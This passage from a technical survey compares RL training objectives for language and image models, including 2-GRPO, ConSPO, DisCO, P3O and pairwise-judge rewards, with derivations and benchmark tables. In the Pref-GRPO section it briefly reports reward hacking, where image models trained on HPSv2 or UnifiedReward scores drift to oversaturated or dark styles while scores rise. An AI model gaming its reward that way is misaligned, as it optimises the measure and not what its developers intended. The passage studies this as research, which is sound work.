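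A group of 16 contains 120 such pairs, but the pairs share answers, so together they carry less than 120 times the information of one pair. If right and wrong answers have gradients of similar size, and the noise is much larger than the average gradient, a group of $G$ answers is about as informative as $G-1$ answers with a known pass rate. Sixteen answers therefore count as about 15 in one group, but as about eight when split into separate pairs.

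Comparing two answers can produce a noisier update than using no baseline. Under the same assumptions, the variance of a 2-GRPO update is $2(1-p)$ times the variance from reinforcing only the right answers. This ratio is 1.8 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.2 at a pass rate of 0.9, so the comparison adds noise on hard prompts and reduces it on easy ones.

Wu and colleagues reduce noise by putting more prompts in each batch. A batch of 256 prompts with two answers each has 512 answers, the same as 32 prompts with 16 answers each. Adding prompts also reduces the noise from the choice of prompts, which larger groups can't reduce.

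### Hard prompts and discarded pairs

At a pass rate of 0.1, only 18% of pairs contain both a right and a wrong answer, compared with 81% of groups of 16. The comparison looks less one-sided when both methods generate the same total number of answers.

| 16 answers at a pass rate of 0.1 | One group of 16 | Eight pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts covered | 1 | 8 |
| Chance that each group is mixed | 81% | 18% |
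| Average number of right-wrong pairs | 21.6 | 1.44 |

The 21.6 pairs in the larger group overlap heavily because they share only 1.6 right answers on average. Eight pairs contain the same average number of right answers, but some of those answers are paired with each other and therefore wasted.

Wu and colleagues argue that because 2-GRPO generates fewer answers per prompt, it can train on more prompts and make more updates. It could also return to the same prompt eight times, drawing two answers each time. If the pass rate stayed at 0.1, the chance of finding at least one right answer would be 81%, the same as with 16 answers at once. If training raised the pass rate by one percentage point between visits, the chance would be 90%. The argument depends on 2-GRPO generating as many answers in total as GRPO with 16 answers per prompt.

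Another way to handle tied pairs is to discard them and sample again, as in dynamic sampling. At a pass rate of 0.1, this takes an average of 5.6 pairs, or about 11 answers, to get one mixed pair. Discarding ties also changes what training maximises, because the average advantage equals $r-p$ only when tied pairs count as zeros. If every pair is mixed, a right answer always gets +1, no matter how hard the prompt is.

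| Method | Quantity maximised for each prompt | Value of a small gain at $p=0.1$ relative to $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-GRPO | $p$ | 1.0 |
| GRPO with very large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 1.7 |
| 2-GRPO with tied pairs replaced | $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 2.8 |

Replacing tied pairs therefore gives hard prompts more weight than even ordinary GRPO does. With one mixed pair from every prompt, each prompt has equal weight, as in GroupDPO. This may be useful, but it isn't a more efficient version of the same method. Wu and colleagues warn that an implementation can skip computing gradients for tied pairs but must still count those gradients as zeros.

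The same distinction explains an apparent conflict with *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, which finds a bias among mixed groups. Its analysis also shows that the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate when uniform groups are included. Pairs are the extreme case of this bias among mixed groups, because a mixed pair has a mean of 0.5 whatever the true pass rate.

### The experiments

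According to Wu and colleagues, 2-GRPO achieved 98.1% of the average performance of GRPO with groups of 16, using 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's answers. The training problems came from MATH or a 7,500-problem sample of DAPO's dataset. The table gives the average of the October 2025 version's scores on five mathematics benchmarks. Each score is the mean accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

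| Model and training data | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 94% |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 103% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 85% |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 89% |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 94% |

The last column is a stricter measure than the share of the final score, because the models could already solve some problems before training. By this measure, 2-GRPO kept most of the improvement but lost about a seventh of it on the DeepSeek model.

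Pairs fell further behind on some individual benchmarks. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DAPO problems scored 64.8% with pairs and 69.7% with groups of 16. The DeepSeek model trained with pairs solved 46.8% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56.4% with groups of 16. Other results favoured pairs. For example, the Qwen 7B model trained on MATH scored 4.6 points higher with pairs on the same AIME measure. AIME has 30 problems, so these AIME differences amount to only one to three problems.

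These runs did not test the argument that the saved budget can be used for more training. Both methods made ten passes over the same prompts, so 2-GRPO generated 20 answers per prompt and ordinary GRPO generated 160. For a prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.01, the chance of generating at least one right answer would be 18% with 20 answers and 80% with 160. 2-GRPO also made about 290 updates, compared with 2,300 for ordinary GRPO, although the paper says elsewhere that 2-GRPO updates more frequently. Its learning rate was eight times as high.

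The experiments therefore show that training with much less compute can come close to the usual result, but they don't isolate the effect of group size. A useful comparison would train with groups of 16, stop after the same 150,000 answers and use the same higher learning rate. If that run did equally well, the reduction in compute would come from shorter training rather than smaller groups. In a separate comparison of groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on MATH, training reward rose with the total number of answers and followed a similar course for all four sizes.

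### Later evidence on group size

Zhou and colleagues compared group sizes while keeping the number of answers per update fixed. Their theory predicts a best size that balances the error from estimating the baseline with few answers against the error from using fewer prompts. On GSM8K, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint they examined except the earliest, but most differences were not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, with 1,024 answers per update, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.8% with groups of 4, 74.9% with groups of 8 and 78.2% with groups of 64. Each score came from a single run, and the dip at 8 suggests that noise accounts for much of the variation.

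The length of training may matter more. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test groups of 8 to 2,048 answers. Models trained with small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while those trained with large groups kept improving. The best group size therefore rose with the computing budget, up to a limit. With 32 prompts per batch, it reached 512 on fairly easy problems but less on hard ones, where large groups used many answers on problems the model couldn't yet solve. Cheng and colleagues suggest that large groups also spread progress more evenly across problems, because learning one problem can undo progress on another. These findings are compatible with pairs working well in a short run, but make it less likely that pairs would remain the best choice in a long one.

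Studies in which larger groups meant more answers in total found modest benefits. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a method related to GRPO, with the same number of updates for each group size. Increasing the group from 4 answers to 16 raised accuracy by 0.37 points with one attempt per problem, and by 1.93 points when one success in 32 attempts was enough. Larger groups seem to help most with problems the model rarely solves. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains models to use search, reducing groups from five answers to three lowered the score by 0.9 points because more groups contained only successes or only failures. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) likewise attributes GRPO's improvement with larger groups mainly to a drop in the number of such groups.

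*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) measured how closely the direction of a batch's gradient matched a more precise estimate of the gradient. With 4,096 answers per batch, groups of 16 were close to the best size for GRPO in every setting. PPO did about as well or better with small groups. PPO's value function already supplies a baseline, so this difference supports the view that GRPO needs groups mainly to estimate one.

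The smallest groups had four answers in Zhou and colleagues' training runs and eight in Cheng and colleagues'. Neither study directly tests 2-GRPO, and the best group size for a given budget remains unsettled.

### How much of DPO is in 2-GRPO

The claim that GRPO is secretly DPO rests on the fact that both methods' gradients contrast right answers with wrong ones, which *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* also found. But the October version of *It Takes Two* defines a contrastive loss so broadly that the two sides can have any weights. REINFORCE with a baseline would also meet this definition, so two methods can both meet it without being equivalent.

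2-GRPO, like GRPO with larger groups, lacks DPO's reference-based margin and the weight that shrinks as this margin grows. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, they get advantages of +1 and −1, however strongly the policy already prefers the right answer. The 2-GRPO objective also has no term that keeps the policy near an older model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) blurs this difference by writing 2-GRPO as approximately the DPO loss, with the sampling policy as the reference. For a small margin $m$,

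$$-\log\sigma(m) \approx 0.693 - \frac{m}{2}$$

so DPO's loss is nearly a straight line and its weight stays near one half. The approximation is reasonable if the reference model is refreshed with every batch, as in Meta's online mathematics runs, but not once large margins have built up against a fixed one. 2-GRPO is therefore close to one particular form of online DPO, apart from GRPO's division by length. It is much less like DPO on stored pairs.

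### Graded rewards and P3O

With graded rewards, as noted earlier, GRPO keeps only the order of the two rewards in a pair. The standard deviation is half their difference, so the higher-reward answer always gets

$$\frac{r_1 - (r_1+r_2)/2}{(r_1-r_2)/2} = 1$$

and the other gets −1. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. Wu and colleagues' theory covers right-or-wrong rewards, where this loss of information doesn't arise.

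P3O, an older method introduced in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), avoids the problem by leaving out the division. It also samples two answers to each prompt, but it multiplies their contrast by $r_1-r_2$, so the first pair in the example gets 80 times the weight of the second. P3O comes from the ordinary policy gradient, using the second answer's reward as the baseline for the first. Wu, Zhu and colleagues had already observed that DPO's gradient has a similar direction but a different weight.

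P3O did well against online DPO in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, online DPO's KL divergence was 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward. On questions from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO's win rate against P3O was 49.5% when judged by the reward model and 45.4% when judged by GPT-4. P3O's win rate against PPO, also judged by GPT-4, was 57.0%. These tests covered chat and summarisation, so they don't show how P3O would compare with 2-GRPO on mathematics.

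P3O also shows how a pairwise margin can work with fresh answers. Its more stable version clips the two answers jointly, based on how much the difference between their log-probabilities has changed since sampling. Once that difference has grown by a set amount $\epsilon$ in favour of the better answer, the pair stops contributing to the update. This is a hard margin like SLiC's, but it is measured from zero again with each new batch, so it limits the change in one round of training.

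## ConSPO: a contrastive loss with a margin on fresh groups

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective*, published in May 2026, introduces ConSPO (Contrastive Sequence-level Policy Optimization). ConSPO uses a margin to keep right and wrong answers moving apart over many rounds of training. This is nearly the opposite of the margin's purpose in P3O, which is to limit how far two fresh answers can move apart in one round. Like GRPO, ConSPO samples a group of answers from the changing policy and checks which are right, but its loss is closer to SimPO's. It is therefore a direct attempt to use a margin loss with online group sampling.

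### Two complaints about GRPO

The argument for ConSPO starts from GRPO rewritten as a contrast between right and wrong answers. One complaint is that GRPO contrasts clipped importance ratios, which measure how much token probabilities have changed since sampling, rather than the probabilities the policy uses to generate text. Suppose a right answer has an average log-probability of −0.9 per token and a wrong one −0.5. An update that gives their tokens ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, respectively, widens the gap between their GRPO scores from 0 to 0.2. The average log-probabilities are now about −0.80 and −0.61, so the wrong answer is still more probable per token.

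This complaint is weaker than it sounds. At the first update after sampling, the averaged ratio and the average log-probability have the same gradient, so the choice between them matters only for later updates on the same batch. Accuracy also depends on the total probability of all right answers, so a policy that spreads probability over many of them can do well even if its most probable answer is wrong.

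The other complaint is that GRPO gives all correct answers in a group equal credit and all wrong ones equal blame, regardless of their current scores.

### DisCO, the predecessor

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, had already rewritten GRPO as the same contrast, but they objected mainly to the factor that multiplies it, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives very hard and very easy prompts less weight. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without this factor, it soon had more problems on which all its answers were right, and fewer on which all were wrong, than with GRPO. Li and colleagues write that Dr. GRPO reduces this bias, but Dr. GRPO's factor is $p(1-p)$, which makes the bias worse.

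DisCO (Discriminative Constrained Optimization) drops the factor and the clipping. In one version, an answer's score $s$ is its average log-probability per token, as in SimPO. With $N^+$ right and $N^-$ wrong answers, DisCO maximises

$$-\frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\tau\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{N^-}\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}e^{(s_j-s_i)/\tau}\Big)$$

The exponential gives more weight to wrong answers with high scores, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much more. Li and colleagues justify this weighting with an example in which one right answer scores 0.5, one wrong answer scores 0.9 and 99 other wrong answers score 0.001. The right answer outscores 99 of the 100 wrong ones, so an average over pairs looks excellent even though the model gives a wrong answer the highest score.

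### ConSPO's loss, step by step

ConSPO uses the same average log-probability as its score. It then compares each right answer with all the wrong ones through a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. Before the comparison, it subtracts a margin $m$ from the right answer's score:

$$\frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\tau\log P_i,\qquad P_i=\frac{e^{(s_i-m)/\tau}}{e^{(s_i-m)/\tau}+\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

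Other right answers play no part in $P_i$. If $P_{ij}$ is the share that wrong answer $j$ gets in the same comparison, the coefficients on the gradients of the scores are

$$\text{right: }\frac{1-P_i}{N^+},\qquad \text{wrong: }-\frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}P_{ij}$$

A right answer that is well ahead has a share close to 1 and gets only a small push. In DisCO, each right answer has the coefficient $1/N^+$ however far ahead it is. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* criticises DisCO for ignoring the second complaint, but this criticism is fair only for right answers.

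For a group of two right and three wrong answers, with no margin, the table compares GRPO's coefficients at the first update with ConSPO's at two temperatures.

| Answer | Score | GRPO | ConSPO, $\tau=0.2$ | ConSPO, $\tau=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.4 | 0.245 | 0.231 | 0.372 |
| Right | −0.8 | 0.245 | 0.432 | 0.375 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −0.163 | −0.468 | −0.256 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.163 | −0.172 | −0.251 |
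| Wrong | −1.1 | −0.163 | −0.023 | −0.241 |

At the low temperature, the loss works as intended. The right answer that ranks below two of the wrong ones gets nearly twice the push of the other right answer, and the most probable wrong answer gets 20 times the push of the least probable. At the high temperature, these differences almost disappear.

The ConSPO experiments used a temperature of 10. Average log-probabilities seldom differ by more than about one, so dividing the differences by 10 means ConSPO gives almost equal credit within a group, as GRPO does. The researchers report that very low temperatures made training less stable, possibly because a few high-scoring wrong answers then dominated the update.

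### A margin that grows during training

A large fixed margin asks for separation on fresh answers before the policy has had time to learn it from earlier ones. ConSPO starts with no margin, when it is enough to rank right answers above wrong ones, and raises it gradually. If $u$ is the share of training completed,

$$m=\frac{M}{2}\Big(1-\cos\big(\pi\min(u/0.3,\,1)\big)\Big),\qquad M=0.01$$

The margin is 0.0025 after 10% of training, 0.0075 after 20%, and 0.01 from 30% onwards.

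ConSPO's final margin of 0.01 is also more realistic for fresh answers than SLIME's 1.5. Within GSPO's clipping limits, two answers could move 0.01 apart in about 14 rounds, while reaching SLIME's margin would take more than 2,000. ConSPO's margin is soft, so answers that miss it are only pushed apart slightly harder. However, the margin grows with training time, so it would keep rising even if the policy had stopped separating its answers.

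In the actual runs, the margin was too small to matter. The softmax divides it by the temperature, so the full margin changes an exponent by only 0.001. In the example, it raises the first right answer's coefficient from 0.3716 to 0.3717. To have a noticeable effect at this temperature, the margin would have to be hundreds of times larger, and fresh answers would then almost never reach it. A lower temperature would let a small margin have a noticeable effect, but it would also make the updates more uneven.

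### Training without clipping

ConSPO's score depends only on the current policy, so the loss has no importance ratio or clipping and doesn't measure how far the policy has moved since it generated the answers. At a temperature of 10, the softmax does little to weaken the push on answers that are already well separated, though in principle this effect could partly replace clipping. If a wrong answer's average log-probability falls from −0.5 to −3, its weight relative to the other wrong answers drops by only 22%.

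DisCO has a separate safeguard. It adds a penalty once the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current policy exceeds a limit $\delta$:

$$\beta\,\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)-\delta\big)^2$$

With $\delta=0.0001$ and $\beta=1{,}000$, the penalty has no effect at the typical divergence of 0.00002 but grows quickly once the divergence exceeds $\delta$. The penalty restricts the whole policy, whereas clipping restricts single tokens or answers. Li and colleagues made four updates per batch with the penalty, and entropy stayed steady. When they put clipped ratios back into a simpler version of DisCO, entropy collapsed and accuracy fell.

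ConSPO has no such penalty, and its experiments don't test training on old answers. Plain REINFORCE collapsed on old answers in the runs by Yao and colleagues, and ConSPO at a temperature of 10 behaves much like a policy gradient with nearly constant weights. It may therefore need either frequent sampling or a limit like DisCO's.

### Results on mathematics

ConSPO was tested mainly on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with about 40,000 training problems and eight answers per problem. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it averaged 44.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks. The strongest of the seven baselines was SAPO with 42.8, followed by GMPO with 42.7. The comparison did not include GSPO, which, like GMPO, uses the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios. The table gives average scores for the methods included in most runs.

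| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO | DisCO | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| The same model, DAPO's training problems | 33.5 | 39.9 | 40.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, four benchmarks | 12.9 | 27.4 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.4 | 30.3 | 29.8 | 31.9 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
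| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 47.2 | 49.9 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Not reported | 60.2 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 63.0 |

ConSPO has the best average in every row, which is better evidence for the method than any single score. The researchers evaluated each method every 100 steps and reported its best result.

DisCO's lead over GRPO varied between experiments, which suggests some caution about the size of ConSPO's lead. In their own experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Li and colleagues reported six-benchmark averages of 53.3 for DisCO and 45.7 for GRPO, a lead of 7.6 points. In the ConSPO experiments, which used the same starting model and training problems but a different sampling temperature, the lead was 1.7 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it shrank from about 3.5 points to 0.3.

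The DisCO experiments also included TRPA, which trains on fresh answers with the DPO loss and a KL penalty. It scored slightly above GRPO on the smaller model, 47.0 to 45.7, and slightly below it on the larger one, 57.8 to 59.2. This agrees with Meta's finding that DPO and GRPO perform about equally well on fresh answers.

### What could explain ConSPO's lead

The ConSPO researchers changed one part of the loss at a time on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

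| Version of ConSPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 44.4 |
| No margin | 44.1 |
| Fixed margin | 43.9 |
| Clipped ratios as scores | 43.4 |
| Plain difference between right and wrong answers, without the softmax | 42.7 |

The researchers conclude that the scheduled margin helps. But unless the fixed margin was far larger than 0.01, the first three rows come from almost identical losses. Their half-point spread is probably ordinary variation between runs, which also makes the one-point drop with clipped ratios hard to interpret.

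Removing the softmax caused the largest drop, 1.7 points. At the temperature the researchers used, the softmax barely directs updates to the answers that need them, although they credit it with doing so. It does change how much each prompt counts, because when all scores in a group are similar, the combined weight of the group's right answers is about $N^-/(N^-+1)$, which is larger for harder prompts.

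| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO | DisCO | ConSPO, $\tau=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The plain difference in the ablation comes from a formula that includes GRPO's factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the researchers kept that factor, the test changed both how prompts are weighted and how credit is assigned within groups. DisCO's experiment without the factor suggests that prompt weighting matters on its own.

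Other online results give little reason to think credit within a group matters much. Leng and colleagues tested one loss that uses only the difference between the mean implicit rewards of right and wrong answers, so it treats all right answers in a group alike. Another loss they tested uses a softmax. These losses scored about the same once a fine-tuning term was added.

### When rewards are graded

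ConSPO needs a clear division into right and wrong answers, which a reward model for chat does not provide. Labeling the higher-scoring answers as right would make the loss ignore how much better they are. DPO also ignores the size of this difference, so *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) used the gap between two answers' ratings only to choose which pairs to include. Raising the minimum gap from one rating point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

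A loss can keep this information by making its target margin depend on the difference in rewards. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (2024) did this for language models. For each pair, its loss targets a gap in log-ratios proportional to the reward difference divided by the standard deviation of the rewards of all sampled answers to the prompt. This quotient equals the difference between the two answers' group-relative advantages. A margin loss can therefore compute its margins directly from the advantages, which in GRPO only multiply the gradient.

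Several methods from 2026 develop related ideas, but their experiments concern image generation, route planning and packing problems, not language models.

### Target scores for whole groups of images

Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, introduced Diffusion LAIR for diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. The exact probability of an image is too hard to compute, so their implicit reward $s_i$ measures how much better the model removes noise from image $i$ than a fixed reference model does. For $N$ images made from the same prompt, the loss is

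$$-\sum_i w_i s_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}-\frac1N$$

Images with above-average weight in the softmax have a positive $w_i$, and the squared term stops the scores from growing without limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives each image a target score of $s_i^*=N w_i/(2\lambda)$. The margin between two images is the difference between their target scores, so it grows with the difference in reward.

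The table applies this to the four rewards that earlier made DPO and GRPO disagree, with $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=1$.

| Reward | GRPO coefficient | LAIR weight | LAIR target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.433 | 0.223 | 0.446 |
| 0.02 | −0.138 | −0.073 | −0.145 |
| 0.01 | −0.144 | −0.074 | −0.149 |
| 0.00 | −0.150 | −0.076 | −0.152 |

LAIR and GRPO both lower the second answer, unlike DPO, and LAIR's weights are nearly proportional to GRPO's coefficients. The two methods differ later, because LAIR changes each score less as it approaches its target. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) had already derived starting weights of the same form for text.

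Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion models on a fixed collection of images, so they did not test the loss on fresh samples. To see how much the size of the rewards mattered, they replaced the rewards with ranks, or kept only the identity of the best image. On one set of prompts, the ImageReward score rose from 0.17 before training to 0.58 with ranks, 0.78 with only the best image identified, and 0.81 with full rewards. Identifying only the best image therefore gave about 95% of the improvement that full rewards gave on this measure.

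### Routes and knapsacks

In combinatorial optimisation, a model builds a solution, such as a delivery route, step by step, and a program computes its exact cost or value. The methods below sample new solutions from the current policy during training, so they are closer to GRPO's setting than LAIR is. *UCPO* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier one, BOPO, as multiplying the gap in log-probabilities by the ratio of the two solutions' costs. For routes of length 8 and 10, the factor is 1.25. This factor makes the initial push stronger and makes it fade sooner, but it doesn't set a target margin.

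RWPO does set one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, apply a logistic loss to each pair in both directions. The direction that favours the worse solution has a weight of 1, while the direction that favours the better one has

$$\omega=1+\lambda\,\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\text{average gap in the batch}}$$

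The two directions balance when the log-probability gap reaches $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\omega$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\lambda=1$, the target log-probability gap is 13.9 for a pair with an average reward gap and 1.9 for a pair with a tenth of that reward gap. When two solutions are equally probable, the constant parts cancel and the push is exactly proportional to the reward gap, as in a group-relative update without division by the standard deviation.

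Zhang and colleagues tested RWPO on the orienteering problem, in which a traveller collects as many prizes as possible within a distance limit. On problems with 100 stops, RWPO collected 33.29 on average, compared with 33.26 for preference optimisation without reward gaps. At 1,000 stops, without further training for larger problems, RWPO averaged 99.6 and preference optimisation without reward gaps averaged 41.2. POMO, a policy-gradient method, collected 79.3. POMO did slightly better than RWPO on a knapsack problem with 1,000 items. The comparison with ordinary preference optimisation does not isolate the effect of the reward weights, because RWPO also adds the loss in the reverse direction.

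*APO2CS* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) divides each pair's quality gap by the largest gap among the sampled solutions to get a number $\hat\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the pair's loss by $1+\hat\gamma$ and adds $\beta\hat\gamma$ to the log-probability gap inside the sigmoid. SimPO instead subtracts its margin there, which keeps the gradient large for longer. Adding a term makes the gradient shrink sooner, as if the policy had already separated the pair.

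The two changes therefore work against each other. If two solutions are equally probable and $\beta=1$, a pair with almost no quality gap has a weight of 0.50 and the pair with the largest gap has a weight of 0.54. With $\beta=2$, the weight of the pair with the largest gap falls to 0.24, so it gets the smaller update even though it is the clearest comparison. Subtracting the term with $\beta=1$ would give that pair a weight of 1.46.

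Even so, APO2CS did better than binary preferences on the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. In a version that compared only complete tours, the average excess over the best-known tour length fell from 0.51% to 0.33% with 50 cities and from 0.59% to 0.36% with 100. The full method, which also compares parts of tours, reduced it to 0.14% and 0.10%.

These methods can rely on exact costs, but a reward model for text makes errors, so the choice of divisor for the reward gap matters. Yang and colleagues divide by the largest gap for the same problem. For four answers with rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, this would turn a difference of 0.02 into the maximum value of 1, much as GRPO's standard deviation magnifies small differences. RWPO divides by an average over the whole batch, so a group of near-ties keeps small target margins as long as other groups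 contain larger differences.

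## Pairwise judgements turned into group rewards

ConSPO brings comparisons into online group training by changing the loss. Developers can instead keep GRPO's loss and compute its rewards from comparisons. A judge, usually another language model, compares the answers in a group two at a time. Each answer's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons it wins, and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual. This suits tasks such as report writing, where no program can check the answer and picking the better of two answers may be easier than scoring each one consistently.

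### Four answers, six comparisons

Suppose a judge compares every pair in a group of four answers and ranks them consistently. The answers' win rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373. The last column gives the advantages GRPO would compute from scores of 1.00, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00.

| Answer | Comparisons won | Win rate | Advantage from win rate | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
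| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 | −0.60 |

The win-rate advantages do not depend on the size of the true gaps in quality. In this example, they raise the probability of the second answer, as DPO did earlier with the same rewards, while using the scores as rewards lowers it. Win rates and DPO agree because both depend on the number of comparisons an answer won minus the number it lost. Apart from GRPO's division by length, the first update with win-rate rewards therefore points in the same direction as the first update with an averaged DPO loss and zero margins.

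### Judgements that go round in a circle

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each answer wins one of its two comparisons. All three win rates are 0.5, so all three advantages are zero.

In a larger group, a circle can distort the update without cancelling it. Suppose the judge of the four answers above makes one mistake and prefers answer 4 to answer 1. Answers 1 and 2 now have two wins each, and answers 3 and 4 have one, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The standard deviation of the win rates falls from 0.373 to 0.167, but dividing by it restores the update to its full size, even though the judgements contradict one another. An averaged DPO loss would make a smaller update here.

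*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found circles in 5 to 9% of groups of four answers when strong language models were the judges. A judge that guessed at random and never declared a tie would produce them in 62.5% of groups. The researchers treat circles as random errors and discard judgements until no circles remain, trying to discard as few as possible. In the example, discarding the judgement that 4 beats 1 is enough. Each answer's reward is then its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, here 2, 1, −1 and −2.

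Circles can also reflect what most people really prefer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no set of scores can reproduce such preferences. Zero advantages are reasonable in that case, because no ranking of the three is correct.

Liu and colleagues tested these rewards with both GRPO and GSPO, using 1,000 chat prompts and Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, averaged over five training runs.

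| Reward | GRPO, Qwen3-14B | GSPO, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| A score from 1 to 10 for each answer | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Win rates | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| Wins minus losses, circles removed | 52.9 | 52.5 |

Win rates beat separate scores by 3.2 points with GRPO and 1.7 with GSPO. Removing circles added another 1.3 and 0.6 points respectively, but results varied by about a point between runs. On the first turn of MT-Bench, separate scores beat win rates under both methods. The results show that both methods can learn online from pairwise judgements without a pairwise loss.

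Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller model with DPO on the best and worst of 16 answers. With the same judge, the model reached only 48.8, or 49.3 when they repeatedly generated new pairs. This doesn't show that GSPO's loss is better, because DPO learned from two answers per group while GSPO learned from all of them.

### Pref-GRPO and tiny differences in score

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used win rates to train FLUX.1-dev, a model that generates images from text. Reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, and GRPO exaggerates the gaps when it divides by the standard deviation. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking, a form of over-optimisation, to it. When the reward model was HPSv2, scores kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps. When it was UnifiedReward, the images shifted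 towards an unnaturally dark style.

Training used 5,000 prompts with eight images each. For Pref-GRPO, the model UnifiedReward-Think compared every pair. The baselines used GRPO with ordinary scores. Another run converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates by counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. Both benchmarks in the table measure how well images match their prompts.

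| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Pairwise judge's win rates (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the dark style, which supports the argument about stability. But the conversion accounts for only 0.7 points of Pref-GRPO's 5.8-point lead over UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 points came with the change of judge.

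Win rates still exaggerate small differences. Four nearly identical images get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 if the judge ranks them consistently. If a group has an even number of answers and the judge can't declare ties, the win rates can't all be equal, so even a judge that guesses produces a full-strength update. Win rates do limit the influence of one unusual score. In a group of eight, a consistent ranking gives the best answer an advantage of 1.53, while scores can give it up to 2.65.

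### Reducing the number of comparisons

Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ answers takes $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four answers, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. Judging each pair in both orders, to offset a judge's preference for the first or second position, doubles the number. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, computing pairwise rewards took 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight and 22 seconds with groups of sixteen, compared with 3 and 5 seconds for ordinary scores. Judging long reports takes much longer than this.

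*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways to rank eight attempts at a travel-planning task. The starting model beat a fixed set of reference answers 16.4% of the time.

| Arrangement | Comparisons for eight answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each answer with one reference answer from the group | 7 | 27.8% |
| Match answers with similar records over three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
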